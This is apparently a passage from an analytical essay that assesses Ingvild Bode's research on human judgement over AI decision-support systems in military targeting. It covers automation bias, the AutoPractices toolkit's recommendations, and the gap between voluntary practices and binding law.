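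Bode applies civilian findings to the military because civilian companies supply much of the technology and the techniques, such as machine learning, are the same. These are good reasons to expect similar flaws in the software, but weaker reasons to expect similar automation bias, which depends on the people and the organisation around them. In the experiment *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and could accept each value or flag it as wrong. An officer vetting targets makes much the same choice, but the participants had the table with the right value in front of them. The officer may have no such table, and may never learn that the man she approved was a civilian. Without that feedback, she could go on trusting a poor system for a long time. But she may also have training, legal duties and colleagues who check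 her work. The civilian research makes over-reliance in targeting likely enough to plan for, but does not show how common it is.

### Distrust, duty and deference

Some soldiers trust these systems too little. A US targeting official told Bloomberg that he would not fully trust Maven because doing so, though faster, would introduce errors. Others fear a "trust gap" in which staff ignore good advice. Bode and Watts describe a fatal case in their own study. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding instruments that correctly showed it climbing. (Bode and Watts mistakenly write that it was descending.) They concluded that operators have to get their level of trust exactly right. Bode's 2026 remarks mention only over-reliance, which is too narrow. Her broader claim still holds, because a person who dismisses the output without examining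 it is not exercising judgement either.

Another objection is that commanders must vet every target, whatever its source. An AI recommendation is then one more lead, like a tip from an informant, and the law requires the same care with both. This is a correct statement of the duty, and it rules out any argument that using an AI DSS removes human responsibility. It also means that one quick approval is little evidence of carelessness if others have already vetted the target. But the duty to vet targets doesn't show that anyone has vetted them, and software that produces many more leads makes the duty harder to fulfil unless the army adds staff or time. Bode's account is sound as a warning about particular workplaces, but it does not establish that people who approve targets with an AI DSS usually do so without judging them.

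People can defer to a machine without trusting it at all, which is the hardest point for the psychological version of Bode's account. The Israeli officer who described 20-second checks of Lavender's names said that the procedure required nothing more. Bode's 2025 brief allows for this, listing data overload and lack of time as mundane reasons why a machine's output may prevail. Her 2026 definition of nominal control also covers it, though she explains such control mainly through over-reliance. An officer may think a target list is poor and approve it anyway, because orders require only one check or because every refusal must be justified to a superior. Training officers to doubt the software would not help in such cases.

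## What Bode and her colleagues propose

In 2024, Nadibaidze and colleagues recommended that anyone using an AI DSS have a real opportunity to compare its output with other intelligence, and follow protocols for assessing the output and the legal, strategic and humanitarian effects of acting on it. They also recommended that armies train staff on the typical weaknesses of people and machines, and on the problems that arise when the two work together. They want developers and users to keep testing and auditing the systems, and the tests to cover how much people contribute. They warn that testing won't remove every fault. It may be impossible to fix some biases in data, or brittleness, the tendency of a machine-learning system to fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

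Bode and her colleagues are more hesitant about speed, although much of their evidence concerns haste. They write that a general limit on the pace of targeting decisions would be "challenging, or perhaps unrealistic", and the only reason they give is current military trends. Armies buy this software largely to go faster, so few would accept such a limit. A single limit would also suit some tasks badly, since a crew under missile attack cannot wait as long as planners choosing a building to bomb. But the researchers insist on limits in some settings, above all in populated urban areas, which would cover most of the strikes in Gaza that they discuss. They don't say what form a limit should take. An army could set a minimum time per target, cap the number of targets one officer approves in an hour, or require a delay before bombing a home. A minimum time would rule out 20-second checks, but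 an officer could still let the time pass without opening the file.

### Why they start from practice

In her May 2025 note on human control, Bode points out that states have endorsed human control or oversight in several declarations without settling how much is enough. She argues that routine use has lowered the standard by default. If so, changing how the systems are routinely used could raise it, and Bode wants to make such changes. She also wants policymakers to decide openly what the standard requires instead of letting it develop through use.

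Bode asks militaries to begin by stating what the person is there to do. That could be answering for the decision, catching the machine's errors, stopping it in an emergency, slowing the process down or protecting human dignity. These purposes need different arrangements. Someone who is there to catch errors needs evidence and time, but a signature is enough if the army only wants someone to blame. Militaries would then identify where using the software widens or narrows the room for judgement, decide what balance is acceptable at each level of risk, and draw on research into how people use computers in other safety-critical fields.

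Bode's team also has a practical reason for working from the bottom up. As of July 2025, no binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI, according to the AutoPractices Project's *Map of Practices* (2025), and the team does not expect states to agree on detailed ones soon.

Reversing the norm may be harder than creating it was. Every navy facing anti-ship missiles had the same reason to automate its air defences, but armies face no comparable pressure to approve targets more slowly. The AutoPractices team argues that armies have some self-interested reasons to do so, because closer human judgement keeps operations in line with strategic goals and unreliable software needs someone to catch its errors. An army that measures success in targets per day may give these reasons little weight. The team also accepts that new bottom-up practices depend on existing policies leaving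 room for them.

### Making the toolkit

AutoPractices, Bode's follow-up to AutoNorms, ran from June 2024 to December 2025 in collaboration with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team sent experts a survey of open-ended questions about how to protect human agency and also held interviews. It sorted the answers into themes and discussed a draft map at two workshops, one online in May 2025 and one in Odense in June. The map it published in September has eight themes: keeping decisions with people, letting them intervene, feedback between users and developers, training, policy, testing, accountability and risk assessment.

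The AutoPractices Project team then drafted a toolkit, sent it to the 21 workshop participants for comment and published it in January 2026 as *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*. It contains 54 practices from 49 contributors, arranged by stage in a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement.

The toolkit's "best practices" are practices that experts recommended. The team did not test them on officers approving targets. Several of the named contributors, such as Bhila, Dorsey and Holland Michel, had already published on the risks of these systems. Another named contributor, Jack Shanahan, is a retired US general who led Project Maven in its first years. The team chose not to publish how many contributors came from each field, so readers cannot tell how many had ever worked in targeting. The team reports a consensus, but the project started from the premise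 that human agency is valuable.

### What it asks of policymakers, developers and users

Above all, the team advises policymakers to set limits before anyone builds or buys a system. They should define where, for how long and against what kinds of target an army may use it, and how much human intervention each level of risk requires. These limits address uses that expand under pressure, as with Lavender's shifting threshold. Policymakers should also classify each system by its role in the use of force, so that an army doesn't treat a program that recommends targets like one that sorts images. They should ask whether routine use will erode skills that staff need when the software fails. Officials who buy systems should test suppliers' claims themselves. One contributor suggested contracts that let users demand free changes if the software no longer suits conditions and human control weakens.

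Bode and her colleagues propose that developers record where the training data came from, who labelled it and what it leaves out, which makes bias easier to spot. Interfaces should offer several courses of action without nudging the user towards one, and display the data points that made something a target. These features counter narrowed options and scores with hidden assumptions, though the team recognises that showing more evidence can also overload the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that civilian users of AI agents have a similar problem, because developers give them hardly any means of following guidelines to double-check outputs.

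Testers should examine how well people understand and use a system, as well as whether it works. The public figures on Maven, for example, give its accuracy but not how many of its errors an officer catches. To measure that, a tester could mix wrong targets with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones officers reject.

Bode and her colleagues propose that users keep training in how to question the software's output, which counters both over-trust and loss of skill. During operations, users should be able to slow or override a system. They should also have several people review a target and stay within the uses that policymakers approved. They should log the targeting process and keep data that investigators can use after an accident, as airlines do with flight recorders. Logs help investigators find where an error began when it has passed through several linked programs.

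None of these practices deals directly with an officer who knows a target list is poor but approves it because superiors want more targets. The team's answer is an organisational culture that welcomes honest feedback, but this describes what an army needs more than how to achieve it.

### One recommendation, step by step

In Geneva in June 2026, Bode picked out two measures from the toolkit for the people who use these systems. Under the one she calls contestation, an officer can check a system's recommendation against other sources. For example, if software recommends bombing a house because a suspected militant's phone is inside, the officer might listen to recent calls, find that the voice belongs to the suspect's brother, and contest the recommendation. Her objection then reaches the people who developed and tested the software, who can look for other phones that have changed hands.

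Bode also proposes consistent documentation, so that concerns are passed up the chain of command. The record for this house would contain the recommendation, the evidence the officer checked, her objection and the commander's response. A commander who orders the strike anyway cannot later claim that nobody warned him. If other officers send similar objections, headquarters can see that the problem is in the software or the threshold rather than in a single file.

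Bode doesn't say whether an objection halts the strike, who has to answer it or how soon, though these details would decide whether the proposal works. Without such rules, an army could log the officer's doubts and still bomb the house. The check also takes time and needs a source that is independent of the phone. If a proper check took ten minutes, one officer could vet six targets an hour, and an army would need 14 officers to match the 80 an hour that one targeting expert gave for Maven.

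### What the group asked of the UN

In its 2025 submission to the UN, the AutoNorms project asked that the General Assembly's debate on military AI focus on decision support, so that states consider how their own practices shape what counts as enough human oversight. It asked states and others to map problematic practices as well as good ones, from development to post-use review. It also asked governments to develop guidance and regulation with academics, civil society and international organisations, alongside a bottom-up process for setting operational standards.

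Mapping problematic practices is the most valuable of these requests and the one states are least likely to grant. An army that reported 20-second checks would give evidence to its critics, and perhaps to prosecutors. Bode and her colleagues have done some of this mapping for air defence and loitering munitions, but their toolkit lists helpful practices instead.

### Voluntary practices and binding rules

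The toolkit does not bind a military that wants more targets faster. The AutoPractices Project assumes that the people involved act in good faith, and it lets each organisation choose its priorities. An army could improve its record-keeping, ignore the advice on speed and still say it was following the toolkit. The Israeli army's stated procedures already include much of what the team recommends for the moment of use. If officers departed from them, as Abraham's sources allege, one more voluntary procedure would probably not have stopped them. The toolkit is more useful to an army that wants to keep human judgement but doesn't know what to ask of its suppliers and trainers.

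Outsiders would struggle to verify that an army follows the practices, because the logs, test results and training data are usually secret. The team's map mentions a verification regime in a single line and doesn't say who would inspect what. It can be hard to establish even whether a person approved an attack. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, but Bode notes that STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Verification would be harder still with decision support, because an inspector would have to find out how carefully someone approved a target.

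Nadibaidze and colleagues allow for legally binding norms as well as bottom-up standards. A binding rule would make skipping a required check a breach and give courts, allies and an army's own lawyers a standard to cite, but it would not solve the problem of verification. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and methods of warfare. Israel and the United States have not joined. Nadibaidze and colleagues think the duty to review should extend to AI DSS, though they concede that it is hard to enforce because states have no common way of doing the reviews. The 2026 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons includes measures for human judgement and control, but a program that only recommends targets would presumably fall outside it.

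Some of the practices overlap with existing law. For example, comparing a recommendation with other intelligence is often part of the duty to verify a target. The AutoPractices team tells readers not to confuse its practices with legal obligations, but it rarely says where the two overlap, so an army could mistake a legal duty for a suggestion. The practices might do more good as the basis for binding rules. A treaty or a national law could require armies to record every target that software recommends and to halt any strike while an objection remains unanswered.

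Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave commanders similar advice in April 2025 that is easier to enforce inside an army. It said commanders should specify the time, place and context in which troops may use a decision support system. Operators involved in lethal operations should qualify by examination, and units should be certified regularly. Each unit should also have a responsible AI officer who documents incidents and harms and reports them to a higher authority, much as the armed services report accidents. A superior can check whether an operator has qualified more easily than whether a unit has an open culture. But CSET's advice is just as voluntary, and it is narrower, since it mostly concerns systems that commanders already have. The incident reports may also go to the same superiors who want more targets.

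No military or government appears to have adopted the toolkit. The CORDIS account of the project lists none. It describes dissemination as continuing, with contributors raising awareness first and organisations adjusting their practices in the long term. The toolkit is less than a year old, so the lack of known adopters is weak evidence against it. Outsiders would also find adoption hard to recognise, because armies already apply many of the practices it recommends to other equipment.
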